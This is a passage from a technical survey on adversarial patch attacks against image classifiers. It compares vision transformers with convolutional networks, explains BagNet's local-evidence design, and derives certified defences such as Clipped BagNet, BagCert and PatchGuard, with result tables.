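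Croce and Hein (2022), in *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, searched 196 positions aligned with the grid and 169 centred on its intersections, where the patch covers a quarter of each of four squares. They optimised a 16-pixel patch at every position for 20 steps, then continued for another 480 steps at the most promising fifth of each type. The attack maximised the difference between the score of the highest-scoring wrong class and that of the correct class.

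Adversarial patches reduced accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet images to 0.0% for DeiT-S and 1.2% for ResNet-50, a difference of 12 images. XCiT-S, a transformer that includes convolutions and computes attention between channels instead of positions, was the most robust of the three at 4.1%. These were ready-made networks without matched training, but their accuracies were so close to zero that there was little difference for training to explain.

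Patch alignment hardly affected accuracy under this attack. Aligned patches produced much larger errors in DeiT-S than unaligned ones, but both types reduced its accuracy to zero. ResNet-50's accuracy was 1.7% with aligned patches and 1.8% with unaligned ones.

Croce and Hein also attacked DeiT-B with a patch fixed in the top left corner. Their attack lowered its accuracy to 0%, compared with the 13.1% that Lovisotto and colleagues had reported for a patch in the same position. DeiT-B had seemed resistant because the older attack failed to find an effective patch.

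The ranking changes again after adversarial training, in which a network learns from images that an attack has altered. Croce and Hein applied the same patch attack to networks that had been trained against faint changes to the whole image. DeiT-S kept 21.4% accuracy, XCiT-S 18.7% and ResNet-50 14.5%. ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network that borrows several design choices from transformers, kept 21.9%. Fu and colleagues tested smaller networks and found that DeiT-T and ResNet-18 were nearly tied against a patch on one square, at 22.5% and 23.5%, but ResNet-18 was ahead when two or more squares were attacked.

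Patches fool vision transformers more easily than convolutional networks when the networks are trained in the ordinary way, the transformers use global attention, and the patch is at a typical position. The difference is in how much effort an attack takes, because an attacker who can search for the best position can fool both kinds of network on nearly every image with a single 16-pixel patch.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

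Three recent studies seem to reach conflicting conclusions about how easily patches fool transformers, mostly because they used different methods to make the patches. None of them compares convolutional networks and transformers with matched training.

Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, report that patches fooled four versions of ViT-B/16, which had to decide whether an image contains a person, on between 40.04% and 99.97% of images. They present this as evidence that patches transfer from convolutional networks to transformers, and their introduction describes making the patches on YOLOv5, a convolutional detector. But their methods section describes adapting the attack to classification and optimising a patch for each transformer over 3,024 to 5,328 steps, so it seems that the technique transferred rather than the finished patches.

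The patches were also very large, covering 30% to 60% of the image during testing, enough to hide much of a person. The researchers didn't test patches of random noise or include a convolutional classifier, so their results can't show how much of the damage came from the patch's content or whether transformers are easier to fool than convolutional networks.

The differences in the four models' rates are still informative because the models share one architecture and therefore the same reach. The version first trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger image collection, had the lowest rate. The rate was 66.4% for the version trained on standard ImageNet and 99.97% for the one trained with DINO, a method that uses images without labels. Pre-training probably explains much of the variation, although the number of attack steps also differed.

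In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) seem to show the opposite. They applied ten existing patches to ImageNet images and measured how often each network predicted the class the patch was designed to produce. This happened on 0.71% of images for ViT-B/16 and 0.67% for Swin-T, compared with 7.04% for ResNet-50 and 46.11% for ResNet-18. Accuracy, which any kind of error lowers, fell from 85.1% to 82.7% for ViT-B/16 and from 82.7% to 60.9% for ResNet-50.

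*ImageNet-Patch* (2022) optimised the patches on the convolutional networks AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet. ResNet-18's high rate is expected because the patches were made partly to fool it. For ViT-B/16 and Swin-T, the experiment measures how well patches made on convolutional networks transfer to transformers. The low rates show that an attacker who has only these patches would mostly fail, but an attacker with access to the transformer could make a patch for it.

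Other results also show that patches transfer poorly between networks. When Gu and colleagues moved 16-pixel patches between their four networks, the fooling rate never exceeded 2.2%. *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026), a review of research on the reliability of transformers, describes similarly weak transfer between transformers and convolutional networks for attacks in general. However, Kumar and Agarwal found that the ten patches lowered ResNet-50's accuracy about nine times as much as ViT-B/16's, though neither network had been used to make them. Patches made on convolutional networks apparently transfer better to other convolutional networks than to transformers.

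Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, show how strongly a reported ranking can depend on placement. They trained a generator to make patches that force a chosen class, and put the patches in the centre, at random, or where Grad-CAM indicated. Grad-CAM is a method that maps which parts of an image support a class, and here they computed the map on a ResNet-50. With patches 32 pixels wide, the success rates were:

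| Network | Centre | Random | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 4.8% | 5.0% | 97.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | 91.5% | 29.5% | 99.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | 96.7% | 2.7% | 98.4% |
| Swin-B | 67.8% | 6.7% | 99.3% |

Whether ViT-B/16 or ResNet-50 appears easier to fool depends on where the patch is placed. With the patch in the centre, ViT-B/16 appears about twenty times as easy to fool. With random placement, ResNet-50 appears slightly easier to fool, and with Grad-CAM placement the two are equal. DenseNet-121, another convolutional network, behaves more like the transformers when the patch is in the centre.

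These numbers should be read with some caution. A jump from 5% to 98% for one network suggests that the generator sometimes failed to learn a working patch, which would reflect the attack more than the network. For some networks, including ViT-B/16, patches placed in the centre did worse when they were four times as large. Two transformers also have identical results for random placement, to two decimal places, which may be a copying error.

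### A checklist for a fair comparison

1. **Match the training.** Use networks of similar size and clean accuracy, with the same data, augmentation and number of training rounds. Where the architectures force a difference, as with normalisation, train a second version of one network to find out how much that choice matters.
2. **Make the patches on the network under test.** Run several attacks on each network and keep the strongest result for every image. For a transformer, include one that targets attention scores. Report patches made on other networks separately, as a test of transfer.
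3. **Vary the position and the alignment.** Cover the whole image, including places where the patch crosses the transformer's grid lines. Report both the average over positions and the result at the worst one, since a network can do well on the first and fail the second.
4. **Keep the area equal.** Measure it as a share of the image and not in pixels, because networks may take in images of different sizes. Choose a size at which neither network fails on every image.
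5. **Measure the same kind of failure.** Count only images that both networks classify correctly without a patch, and decide in advance whether any wrong class counts or only a chosen one. Repeat the test with random noise in place of the patch, so that errors from simply covering the object don't count as successful attacks.

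## Building a classifier that judges small image regions separately

A small patch can affect every feature in the last layer of both ResNet-50 and DeiT-S. BagNet, which Brendel and Bethge derived from ResNet-50, prevents this by classifying each small region of the image separately and then averaging the results. They built it to make a network's decisions easier to explain, and researchers working on adversarial patches adopted it later.

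### From visual words to BagNet

The idea comes from text classification. A program can often tell what a document is about by counting its words and ignoring their order. Bag-of-features classifiers treat images the same way, in steps that *Towards an Accurate and Effective Robot Vision* (2025) describes:

1. Compute a numerical description of many small regions in the training images.
2. Group similar descriptions into clusters. Each cluster is a "visual word".
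3. In a new image, assign each region to the closest cluster and count how often each visual word occurs.
4. Classify the image from these counts.

If the classifier is linear, each visual word has a fixed weight for each class, and a class score is the sum of each word's count times its weight for that class. A region then adds the same amount to the score whatever else is in the image. Before deep learning, the best systems of this family placed the correct class among their five highest-scoring classes for up to 75% of ImageNet images (top-5 accuracy).

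BagNet keeps the additive structure but doesn't use visual words. A deep network turns each region of q by q pixels into a vector of 2,048 numbers. The model then computes local evidence for each class from each vector and averages it across regions to get the class scores.

### Which kernels stay 3 wide

BagNet-33 keeps ResNet-50's 3-wide kernels only in the first block of each stage and uses 1-wide kernels in the other twelve of its 16 blocks (Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues, 2025, *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy*). It also replaces ResNet-50's stem with a 1-wide convolution followed by a 3-wide one. Only the first three of the four stages halve the grid, so the receptive field grows from 3 pixels after the stem to 5, 9, 17 and finally 33. The two smaller versions have receptive fields of 17 and 9 pixels, the widths that result from removing the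 3-wide kernels from the last stage and the last two stages, respectively.

A 1-wide kernel processes the vector at each position separately, so it doesn't enlarge the image region that each vector depends on. BagNet is about as deep as ResNet-50 and can compute a complicated function of each region, but it can't use anything outside that region.

The reduced downsampling keeps the regions close together. With ResNet-50's stride of 32 pixels, regions 17 pixels wide would have 15-pixel gaps between them, and they would cover only about 28% of the image. With BagNet's stride of 8, even the 9-pixel regions overlap by one pixel. Smaller strides also limit how much each later 3×3 kernel adds to the receptive field.

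According to the documentation for the code, *bag of local features models*, BagNet takes in the whole image like any other network, and its small kernels have the same effect as cutting the image into regions. Users therefore don't have to cut it up themselves.

### Accuracy and speed

Brendel and Bethge report a top-5 accuracy on ImageNet of 80.5% for BagNet-17, about the same as AlexNet, and 87.6% for BagNet-33. BagNet-33 trails ResNet-50 by more in top-1 accuracy, the stricter measure used elsewhere in this field, which counts only the highest-scoring class. Berenslab's *BagNets v2*, a retrained version of the networks, lists 66.7% for the original BagNet-33, and Xiang and colleagues give 76.1% for ResNet-50.

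The retrained networks show how accuracy depends on the size of the region:

| Network | Share of a 224-pixel image in one region | Top-1 accuracy | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 0.16% | 46.1% | 70.4% |
| BagNet-17 | 0.58% | 58.3% | 80.8% |
| BagNet-33 | 2.2% | 65.5% | 86.3% |

BagNet-9 picks the right class out of 1,000 for almost half of the images, although each of its features depends on at most a six-hundredth of the image.

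The main reason for retraining was a numerical fault. Some layers in the original networks have weights close to zero, which contribute nothing useful but pass on rounding errors. When berenslab ran the original BagNet-33 in mixed precision, a faster but less precise form of arithmetic, its top-1 accuracy fell from 66.7% to 58.0%. The retrained version scores 65.5% with or without mixed precision. Anyone using the original weights in a defence should therefore measure accuracy at the precision the deployed system will use.

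BagNet is also slower than ResNet-50. Brendel and Bethge measured about 155 images per second for all three BagNets and 570 for ResNet-50, using batches of 64 images. They attribute the difference to BagNet's reduced downsampling, which leaves BagNet-17 with 676 final features instead of 49.

Other measurements show a smaller difference. In *PATCHCURE*, Xiang and colleagues found BagNet up to 1.5 times slower than ResNet-50, and in *PatchGuard* they measured 12.1 milliseconds per image for BagNet-17 and 11.8 for ResNet-50. ResNet-50 processed only about 85 images per second in the *PatchGuard* test, so fixed overheads may have hidden most of the difference.

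### The additive property

Write $e_i(x)$ for the local evidence at position $i$ in the image $x$, so that the class scores $z(x)$ are the average of $e_i(x)$ over all $N$ positions. Now make several separate changes $\delta_1,\dots,\delta_m$ to the image, and let $S_j$ be the set of positions whose regions touch change $\delta_j$. A region q pixels wide can touch two changes only if fewer than q − 1 unchanged pixels lie between them. If the changes are at least q pixels apart, horizontally or vertically, no region touches two of them and the sets $S_j$ don't overlap. Each $e_i$ then responds to one change at most, so

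$$z\Big(x+\sum_j\delta_j\Big)-z(x)=\frac1N\sum_j\sum_{i\in S_j}\big(e_i(x+\delta_j)-e_i(x)\big)=\sum_j\big(z(x+\delta_j)-z(x)\big).$$

The joint effect of the changes on the scores is the sum of their separate effects. This is not true of the probabilities that a softmax computes from the scores.

This lets us trace exactly what a patch contributes. If we run BagNet-17 on an image with and without a 32-pixel patch and subtract one map of local evidence from the other, the difference is nonzero only within a square of at most 36 positions. Adding up those differences and dividing by 676 gives the total change in the class scores. In ResNet-50, every position depends on the whole image, so a high score at one position doesn't show which pixels caused it.

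Four of those 36 positions have regions that lie entirely inside the patch, provided the patch is away from the edges of the image. Their evidence depends only on the patch, so a patch designed to produce evidence for "toaster" at these positions produces the same amount in every image, as long as its alignment with the grid stays the same. BagNet-33 has no such positions because its regions are wider than the patch, so every affected feature also depends on some of the surrounding image.

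Brendel and Bethge used the evidence maps to find the image regions that count most for each class. For the tench, a large fish, these regions often contain fingers in front of a greenish background, because ImageNet's tench photographs tend to show anglers holding up the fish. BagNet-33 and VGG16 misclassified an image of a cleaver as a Granny Smith apple, and the map shows that BagNet-33's evidence came from the edges of green cucumber pieces.

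### Do ordinary networks work the same way?

Several tests compared BagNets with ordinary convolutional networks, the simplest by correlating their class scores. The correlation with VGG16 was 0.70 for BagNet-9, 0.79 for BagNet-17 and 0.88 for BagNet-33. These correlations show that the networks give similar answers, but two networks could do so while processing images differently.

Another test used images scrambled by a texture-synthesis algorithm, which roughly preserves an image's local features but not their arrangement. People find many of the scrambled images hard to recognise. VGG16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, so most of its correct classifications don't require the object's overall shape. The algorithm doesn't work for ResNets and DenseNets, so this result covers only VGG16.

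Brendel and Bethge also tested whether the additive property holds approximately in ordinary networks. They divided each image into squares and masked every second square in every second row with its average colour, one at a time and then all together. In a BagNet whose regions are no wider than the squares, the separate effects add up exactly to the joint effect. They would not add up in a network that needs both a wheel and a frame to recognise a bicycle, because masking either one already removes the evidence. VGG16 showed few interactions between parts more than 30 pixels apart, while deeper and more accurate networks showed more.

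Finally, they masked the 100 squares of 8 by 8 pixels (about 13% of the image) that a given map marked as most important, and measured the probability the network still gave its top class. A lower probability means the network relied more on the regions the map marked.

| Network under test | BagNet-17's map | Best of four maps computed from the network itself |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.151 | 0.162 |
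| ResNet-50 | 0.263 | 0.379 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.371 | 0.479 |
| DenseNet-169 | 0.326 | 0.423 |

BagNet-17 was better at finding these regions than methods with full access to the network under test. The regions that matter to a BagNet therefore also matter to ordinary networks.

Brendel and Bethge conclude that many networks trained on ImageNet at least partly follow a bag-of-features strategy. The evidence is strong for VGG16 and weaker for ResNets, which combine distant parts of the image more and are less affected when small regions are masked. BagNet's accuracy shows that local features are enough for much of ImageNet, but it doesn't by itself show that networks with access to global shape ignore it. The related claim that these networks favour texture over shape is also disputed, for example in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025).

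### Why a BagNet alone is not robust

BagNet limits how many positions a patch can affect but not how much each of them can contribute to the average. Suppose that BagNet-17 correctly classifies an image as "banana", and that "banana" leads "toaster" by an average of 2 points at the 640 positions the patch can't affect, for a total lead of 1,280 points. If the attacker makes "toaster" lead by 36 points at each of the other 36 positions, which are about 5% of all positions, its total lead there is 1,296 points and the classification changes to "toaster".

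Local scores above 50 are realistic, since even some clean photographs produce them. When Xiang and colleagues capped BagNet-17's local scores at 50 on clean ImageNette images, accuracy dropped from 95.5% to 94.7%, which could happen only if some scores exceeded the cap. An attacker who optimises a patch for large scores can probably go higher. In *Defending Against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2021) found that patches designed to work on many images produce unusually long feature vectors in ordinary convolutional networks, which lead a linear classifier to give extreme scores.

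Using smaller regions doesn't solve the problem, because although the attacker can affect fewer positions, the network depends more on the kind of extreme score that an attacker produces. Capping the scores at 5 lowered accuracy by 3 points for BagNet-33, almost 8 for BagNet-17 and almost 19 for BagNet-9. Xiang and colleagues explain that a network with smaller regions gets fewer local predictions right, so those few need large scores to decide the answer.

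A BagNet with plain averaging has no certified accuracy because the scores a patch affects have no useful limit. Switching off the masking step in *PatchGuard* reduced certified accuracy on ImageNette against a 2% patch from 86.7% to 0%.

Limiting the local scores may not reduce accuracy much. Brendel and Bethge replaced every local score in BagNet-33 with 1 if it was above a threshold and 0 if it was below. For some thresholds, top-5 accuracy stayed within 3 to 4 points of the original. The network can therefore classify images mostly from where the evidence for a class appears, without using its strength, which makes safer rules such as clipping, voting and masking practical.

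### What local features cannot represent

Because BagNet adds up its evidence, it can't make one part of an image count only if another part is present. Suppose each wheel adds 2 points to the "bicycle" score and a frame adds 3. A bicycle then scores 7, while a picture of five loose wheels scores 10. Training can change these point values, but no choice of values makes the wheels count only when there is a frame.

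For the same reason, BagNet gives the same output for two images that contain the same regions in different places. It can use an arrangement that fits inside one region, such as an eye next to a beak, but not the outline of a whole animal in a typical photograph. It also can't use context to reject false evidence. A global network could in principle learn that a toaster texture on a small sticker doesn't make the scene a toaster, but a BagNet region inside the sticker contains nothing to suggest that it is part of a sticker.

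Relying on local texture can also make a defence built on BagNet fail on unfamiliar kinds of images, even without an attack. Brendel and Bethge expect a network that recognises cats by their fur to fail on cartoons, which have no fur texture.

### Choosing the size of the regions

Larger regions make the local evidence more accurate but let a patch affect more positions. Xiang and colleagues measured both effects on ImageNette by combining each BagNet with their masking defence.

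| | Clean accuracy | Certified, 1% patch | Certified, 2% patch | Certified, 3% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-33 | 96.3% | 88.9% | 86.0% | 82.1% |
| BagNet-17 | 95.0% | 89.0% | 86.7% | 83.0% |
| BagNet-9 | 91.8% | 85.5% | 82.8% | 79.8% |

(The clean accuracies are for the defence set up against a 2% patch.)

BagNet-9 is worst on every measure because its lower accuracy outweighs the benefit of having fewer affected positions. The choice between BagNet-17 and BagNet-33 depends on how often attacks happen. If an attacked image counts as correct only when it has a certificate, BagNet-33 does better against 2% patches unless attackers target more than about 65% of images. BagNet-33, which uses the larger region, is therefore the better choice for most uses on this dataset.

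The best region size also depends on the task and the image resolution. For CIFAR-10's 32-pixel images, Metzen and Yatsura tried regions from 5 to 13 pixels wide and got their strongest result with 7 pixels, which gave 86% clean accuracy and 60% certified accuracy. On ImageNet they tried 17, 25 and 29 pixels, and the 17-pixel version reached 22.9% certified accuracy.

A defender can start with a region just large enough to contain the details that distinguish the classes, calculate how many positions the largest expected patch can affect, and then train classifiers with a few similar region sizes. These classifiers should be compared by certified accuracy under the intended aggregation rule, since accuracy under plain averaging doesn't measure how well a network tolerates losing part of its evidence.

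### Have later local classifiers caught up?

ResNet-50's lead over the original BagNet-33 on ImageNet has grown from about 9 points to about 14, because the training recipe in PyTorch's *How to train state of the art models using TorchVision latest primitives* raises ResNet-50's accuracy to 80.9%. Retraining by berenslab didn't improve the BagNets, but it used a conventional schedule of 90 passes through the data, so a newer recipe might recover part of the difference.

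The clearest progress on ImageNet came from replacing the convolutional network with a vision transformer. In *PATCHCURE* (2023), Xiang and colleagues restrict the transformer's attention to small groups of tokens. Their defences gain 16 to 23 points in clean and certified accuracy over earlier ones of similar speed, though some of that gain comes from a better aggregation rule rather than better local features.

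Local networks do better on tasks where the evidence is small. *This actually looks like that* (2024) uses BagNet-33 to detect drusen, small deposits under the retina, in eye scans. The model compares image regions with learned examples, averages the five best matches, and performs about as well as ResNet-50. Averaging so few matches would be risky under attack, because a 32-pixel patch affects up to 64 positions in BagNet-33 and could supply all five.

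Texture is another favourable case. *FLEX-LBP* (2026) learns local binary patterns, which describe each pixel by comparing it with its neighbours, and tests them against features from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. The local patterns did clearly better on Parquet, a set of wood-floor images. The ResNet features were clearly ahead on KTH-TIPS2, where the test images show different physical samples of the materials from those used in training. They were also far less affected by changes in lighting and colour when neither method corrected for them.

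*Toward an Optimal Configuration for Tree Species Classification from Bark Images* (2026) classifies separate regions of a tree trunk and combines the results. With regions 224 pixels wide, accuracy rose from 88.8% with 4 regions to 91.3% with 64, and hardly improved after that. Larger regions worked better even for bark, which has little global shape. Combining the regions with learned weights beat majority voting by 1.1 percentage points with 4 regions and 0.4 with 256. These weights depend on the image, so an attacker might be able to use a patch to raise the weight of the region containing it, much as in self-attention.

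Other recent designs improve accuracy by giving up strict locality. Abbaspour Onari and colleagues combine BagNet-33 with a ResNet-50 to diagnose muscle disease, and the combination predicts better than either network alone. *A Hybrid Fully Convolutional CNN-Transformer Model for Inherently Interpretable Disease Detection* (2025) adds a transformer to BagNet so that the model can relate distant parts of a retinal image. Both designs still produce evidence maps, but a patch can influence distant positions, so the additive property and the limit on affected positions no longer hold for the final prediction.

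## Combining regional evidence and proving that a patch cannot change the answer

A 32-pixel patch can change the local evidence at no more than 36 of BagNet-17's 676 positions. A proof can rely on the other 640, as long as the aggregation rule limits what the 36 can contribute. Plain averaging sets no such limit. Clipped BagNet, BagCert and PatchGuard, three defences from 2020 and 2021, replace it with rules that do.

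Their proofs follow the same plan. For one placement of the patch, the defender works out the lowest score an attacker could give the correct class and the highest score they could give each rival class. If the correct class's lowest score is above every rival's highest score, no patch at that place can change the answer. An image has a certificate if this holds at every placement. The defender doesn't need to run any attack, because the proof assumes the worst possible values at the affected positions.

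### Squashing every local score

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues built Clipped BagNet in 2020. As Xiang and colleagues describe it, the defence replaces each local score $u$ of a BagNet with

$$\tanh(0.05u-1)$$

before adding up the scores. The function tanh is S-shaped, and its values always lie between −1 and 1. A score of 20 becomes 0, a score of 40 becomes 0.76, and a score of 1,000 becomes almost exactly 1, so one extreme score can no longer outweigh hundreds of ordinary ones.

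An attacker can at most bring a rival class's score close to 1 and the correct class's score close to −1 at each affected position, so the rival's lead over $k$ affected positions is less than $2k$. If the correct class leads every rival by more than $2k$ over the unaffected positions, the patch can't change the answer. For BagNet-17 and a 32-pixel patch, that lead has to exceed 72 points over 640 unaffected positions, or about 0.11 points per position.

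Squashing the scores also shrinks genuine evidence. Suppose "banana" scores 5 at some position and "toaster" scores 2. After squashing, the scores are −0.64 and −0.72, a lead of only 0.08. An attacker can gain a lead of almost 2 at each affected position, about 25 times as much.

Xiang and colleagues measured Clipped BagNet's certified accuracy as 7.1% on ImageNet with a 2% patch, 60.9% on ImageNette, and 9.3% on CIFAR-10 with a 2.4% patch. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *A Majority Invariant Approach to Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models*, list a better CIFAR-10 result of 16.2%, which is still low for a network with 83% clean accuracy.

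### Counting votes

BagCert goes further and keeps only the sign of each local score. A score of zero or more counts as one vote for the class, and a negative score counts as no vote. A position can vote for several classes or for none.

A patch that affects $k$ positions can remove at most $k$ votes from the correct class and add at most $k$ votes to a rival. This reduces the correct class's lead over that rival by at most $2k$, so the patch cannot change the answer if the lead over every rival is greater than $2k$. Levine and Feizi introduced this test for a defence that classifies bands or blocks of the image separately. In the version that Zhou and colleagues state, ties go to the class with the lower number, so a lead of exactly $2k$ is enough over a rival with a higher number.

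If BagNet-17's grid gives an image 300 votes for "banana" and 235 for "toaster", with at most one vote per position, "banana" leads by 65. The image fails the test, which requires a lead of more than 72.

However, the test assumes that a patch can lower the lead by 72, which is possible only if all 36 affected positions voted for "banana" beforehand. That may not be true of this image. Suppose that "banana" leads "toaster" by no more than 25 votes within any 6 by 6 window of the grid. Then at least 65 − 25 = 40 votes of the lead lie outside the window, wherever the attacker puts the patch. Even if all 36 positions inside switch to "toaster", "banana" still wins by at least 40 − 36 = 4 votes. The other classes share at most 141 votes, so "banana" leads each of them by at least 159 and passes even the simple test.

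The image therefore has a certificate after all. In this example, it holds as long as no window contains a lead of more than 28 votes.

Metzen and Yatsura prove this location-aware test for BagCert. Let $\Delta_{i,c}$ be the correct class's vote at position $i$ minus the vote for a rival class $c$, which gives 1, 0 or −1. With $R(l)$ as the set of positions that a patch at location $l$ can affect, the condition is

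$$\min_{c}\sum_{i\notin R(l)}\Delta_{i,c}>|R(l)|\quad\text{for every location } l .$$

The right-hand side is $k$ instead of Clipped BagNet's $2k$ only because a vote ranges from 0 to 1 and a squashed score from −1 to 1. Both defences require the margin from the unaffected positions to exceed the largest opposing margin that the affected positions can produce.

The location-aware test is also quick to run. A 32-pixel patch can be placed in 37,249 locations on a 224-pixel image, but the positions it affects always lie within one of 21 × 21 = 441 windows. The defender computes a table of running totals once per class and can then get the sum over any rectangle from four entries. The simple test is still useful when the affected positions don't form rectangles and there are too many possible locations to check one by one.

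Metzen and Yatsura also give a more general condition that works for any aggregation rule in which extra votes for a class never lower its score. The defender removes all votes for the correct class at the affected positions, adds a vote for every rival there, and applies the rule again. If the correct class still wins for every patch location, the image is certified.

Zhou and colleagues look for further certificates by taking the majority answer of three voting classifiers, each of which divides the image differently. Their method first checks whether most of the classifiers give the same answer and are each safe against every patch location. If not, it checks one location at a time and lists the answers that a patch there could force from each classifier. If a patch in one corner can mislead only the first classifier and a patch in another corner only the second, the majority answer stays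 the same in both cases, although neither of those classifiers is safe by itself.

The gain in certified accuracy was small. Against a 5-by-5-pixel patch on CIFAR-10, this method certified 57.8% of images, compared with 57.2% for PatchGuard's masking in the same experiments. Clean accuracy improved more, from 84.5% to 88.1%.

### Training a network to win by a wide margin

A network trained only for accuracy has no reason to win by 72 votes when one is enough. Metzen and Yatsura therefore trained BagCert to increase the margin that the certificate needs. For each training image, they minimised

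$$-\min\left(\min_{c}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Delta_{i,c},\ M\right),$$

where $N$ is the number of positions. The inner minimum is the average lead over the closest rival. Training increases this lead until it reaches the target $M$, after which a larger lead brings no further reward.

For CIFAR-10, BagCert has 1,024 positions, so $M=0.5$ sets a target lead of 512 votes. That is enough to pass the simple test against a patch that affects a 16 by 16 window, or 256 positions. With a 7-pixel receptive field, such a patch is 10 pixels wide. Training therefore prepares the network for patches larger than the usual 5 by 5 pixel patch, which affects 121 positions and requires a lead of more than 242 votes.

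Votes make this training difficult because each vote jumps from 0 to 1, and the slope is zero everywhere except at the jump. Small changes to the weights usually leave all votes unchanged, so the gradient can't be used to improve the weights. Metzen and Yatsura used the step to compute the votes, but used the slope of a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve, to compute the gradient.

They also tried replacing the votes with continuous scores. When they used the sigmoid's output as the score, four of five training runs fell to chance level. A softmax over the classes trained reliably but gave worse results. They attribute the worse results to the softmax forcing each position's scores to add up to 1, which is too restrictive for a small region that could belong to several classes or none.

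On ImageNet, training with the margin objective alone could also get stuck, with nearly identical scores at every position and for every class. Adding a training term that rewards a high total for one class and low totals for the rest prevented this.

The best BagCert model for CIFAR-10 had 86% clean accuracy and 60% certified accuracy. It took 43 seconds to check all 10,000 test images on one graphics processor, compared with 788 seconds for Levine and Feizi's block-based method. The same network still certified some images against patches of 10 by 10 pixels, in line with its training target.

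The location-aware test typically added about 3 points of certified accuracy over the simple test, without changing the network. On ImageNet, it raised certified accuracy from 18.9% to 22.9%. With the simple test, BagCert's trade-off between clean and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was nearly the same as the block method's, although the two use different networks and training. Metzen and Yatsura suspect that both methods were close to the best trade-off the simple test allows.

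### Removing the window with the most evidence

Voting discards the strength of each region's evidence, which lowers accuracy when a network relies on that strength. PatchGuard keeps the strength and removes the evidence that looks most like it came from a patch. An attacker who controls only a window of 36 positions has to put a lot of evidence there to change the answer, which makes the window easy to find.

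Xiang and colleagues apply the following steps to each class separately:

1. Take the local evidence for the class at every position and replace negative values with zero.
2. Find the window with the most evidence for the class. The window has the size of the largest area the expected patch can affect, 6 by 6 positions for BagNet-17 and a 32-pixel patch.
3. Divide the evidence in that window by the class's total evidence. If this share exceeds a threshold $T$, set the evidence in the window to zero.
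4. Add up the evidence that remains.

The class with the highest remaining sum is the answer. By default, $T$ is zero, so the defence removes a window for every class that has any evidence, even in a clean image. Different classes can lose different windows.

In the earlier example, an attacker gave "toaster" a lead of 36 points at each of 36 positions and overturned the answer. PatchGuard would find those 36 positions and remove their evidence for "toaster". Making the patch stronger wouldn't help the attacker, because the defence would remove the added evidence too.

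### Why the rival's score stays bounded

The proof covers every way the attacker might try to avoid the mask. For one rival class, let $t$ be the evidence outside the window that the patch affects. The attacker can't change $t$. Let $e$ be the evidence the attacker creates inside that window, and $e'$ the evidence in whatever window the defence removes. The rival's final score is

$$s=t+e-e' .$$

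There are four cases:

- **The defence removes exactly the affected window.** Then $e'=e$, and the score is $t$.
- **It removes a separate, clean window.** It does so only if that window holds at least as much evidence as the affected one. So $e\le e'$, and the score is at most $t$.
- **It removes a window that partly overlaps the affected one.** Let $q_1$ be the clean evidence it removes, $q_2$ the attacker's evidence it removes, and $q_3$ the attacker's evidence it leaves behind. The removed window holds the most evidence, so $q_1+q_2\ge q_2+q_3$ and therefore $q_3\le q_1$. The score is $t+q_3-q_1$, again at most $t$.
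- **It removes nothing.** This means that no window's share exceeds $T$. For the affected window, $e/(t+e)\le T$, which gives $e\le tT/(1-T)$. The score is then at most $t/(1-T)$.

The last bound is the loosest, so $t/(1-T)$ holds in all four cases. With the default threshold of zero, this bound equals $t$, and the patch can't raise the rival's score above the evidence outside its reach. This holds even though PatchGuard sets no upper limit on local scores.

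An attacker can reduce the correct class's evidence in the affected window to zero, and the defence may then remove the strongest of the remaining windows. The correct class's lowest possible score is the evidence left after both losses.

Suppose "banana" has 900 points of evidence, including 80 in the affected window and 120 in the strongest window of the rest. Its score can't fall below 900 − 80 − 120 = 700. If "toaster" has 400 points outside the affected window, its score can't rise above 400 when $T$ is zero, so no patch at this location can make "toaster" win. The defender repeats the comparison for all 441 windows and all rival classes.

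### What masking costs on clean images

Removing one window from a clean image rarely changes BagNet-17's answer. Xiang and colleagues tried every 6 by 6 window on ImageNette, removing the same one for all classes. Averaged over windows, accuracy fell only from 95.9% to 95.8%. For 7.3% of images, removing at least one of the windows led to a wrong answer, compared with 4.1% that were already wrong without masking. On CIFAR-10, where BagNet sees less detail, the corresponding figures were 27.0% and 14.6%.

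The whole defence takes 16.6 milliseconds per image, compared with 12.1 for BagNet-17 alone, because it runs the network once and does the rest with sums.

A network can also be trained to classify images without relying on its strongest window. After ordinary training, Xiang and colleagues trained BagNet-17 for another 20 passes through the data while hiding the 6 by 6 window with the most evidence for the correct class. The network had to use evidence from elsewhere in the image, as the certificate requires.

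| Dataset and patch size | Certified, ordinary training | Certified, training with masks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 2% | 13.3% | 26.0% |
| ImageNette, 2% | 83.8% | 86.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 2.4% | 31.7% | 47.3% |

Clean accuracy rose slightly on all three datasets. On ImageNet, PatchGuard's certified accuracy is 18.9 points higher than Clipped BagNet's, but 12.7 of those points come from training with masks. Clipped BagNet had no comparable training, so the fairer comparison between the two rules is 13.3% for PatchGuard without mask training against 7.1% for Clipped BagNet.

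The kind of evidence the network was trained to produce also matters. When Xiang and colleagues applied their masking to BagNet-17's local votes instead of its scores, certified accuracy on ImageNette dropped from 86.7% to 74.1% and clean accuracy by 9 points. BagNet is trained by averaging local scores, so much of its evidence lies in the size of those scores. BagCert got good results with votes using a network trained to produce them.

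### How the three defences compared

| Certified accuracy | ImageNet, 2% patch | ImageNette, 2% patch | CIFAR-10, 2.4% patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped BagNet | 7.1% | 60.9% | 9.3% |
| BagCert | 22.9% | not tested | 60% |
| PatchGuard with BagNet-17 | 26.0% | 86.7% | 47.3% |

BagCert led on CIFAR-10. Metzen and Yatsura report that it also beat all earlier defences on ImageNet, but the later version of PatchGuard then took the lead there with 26.0%.

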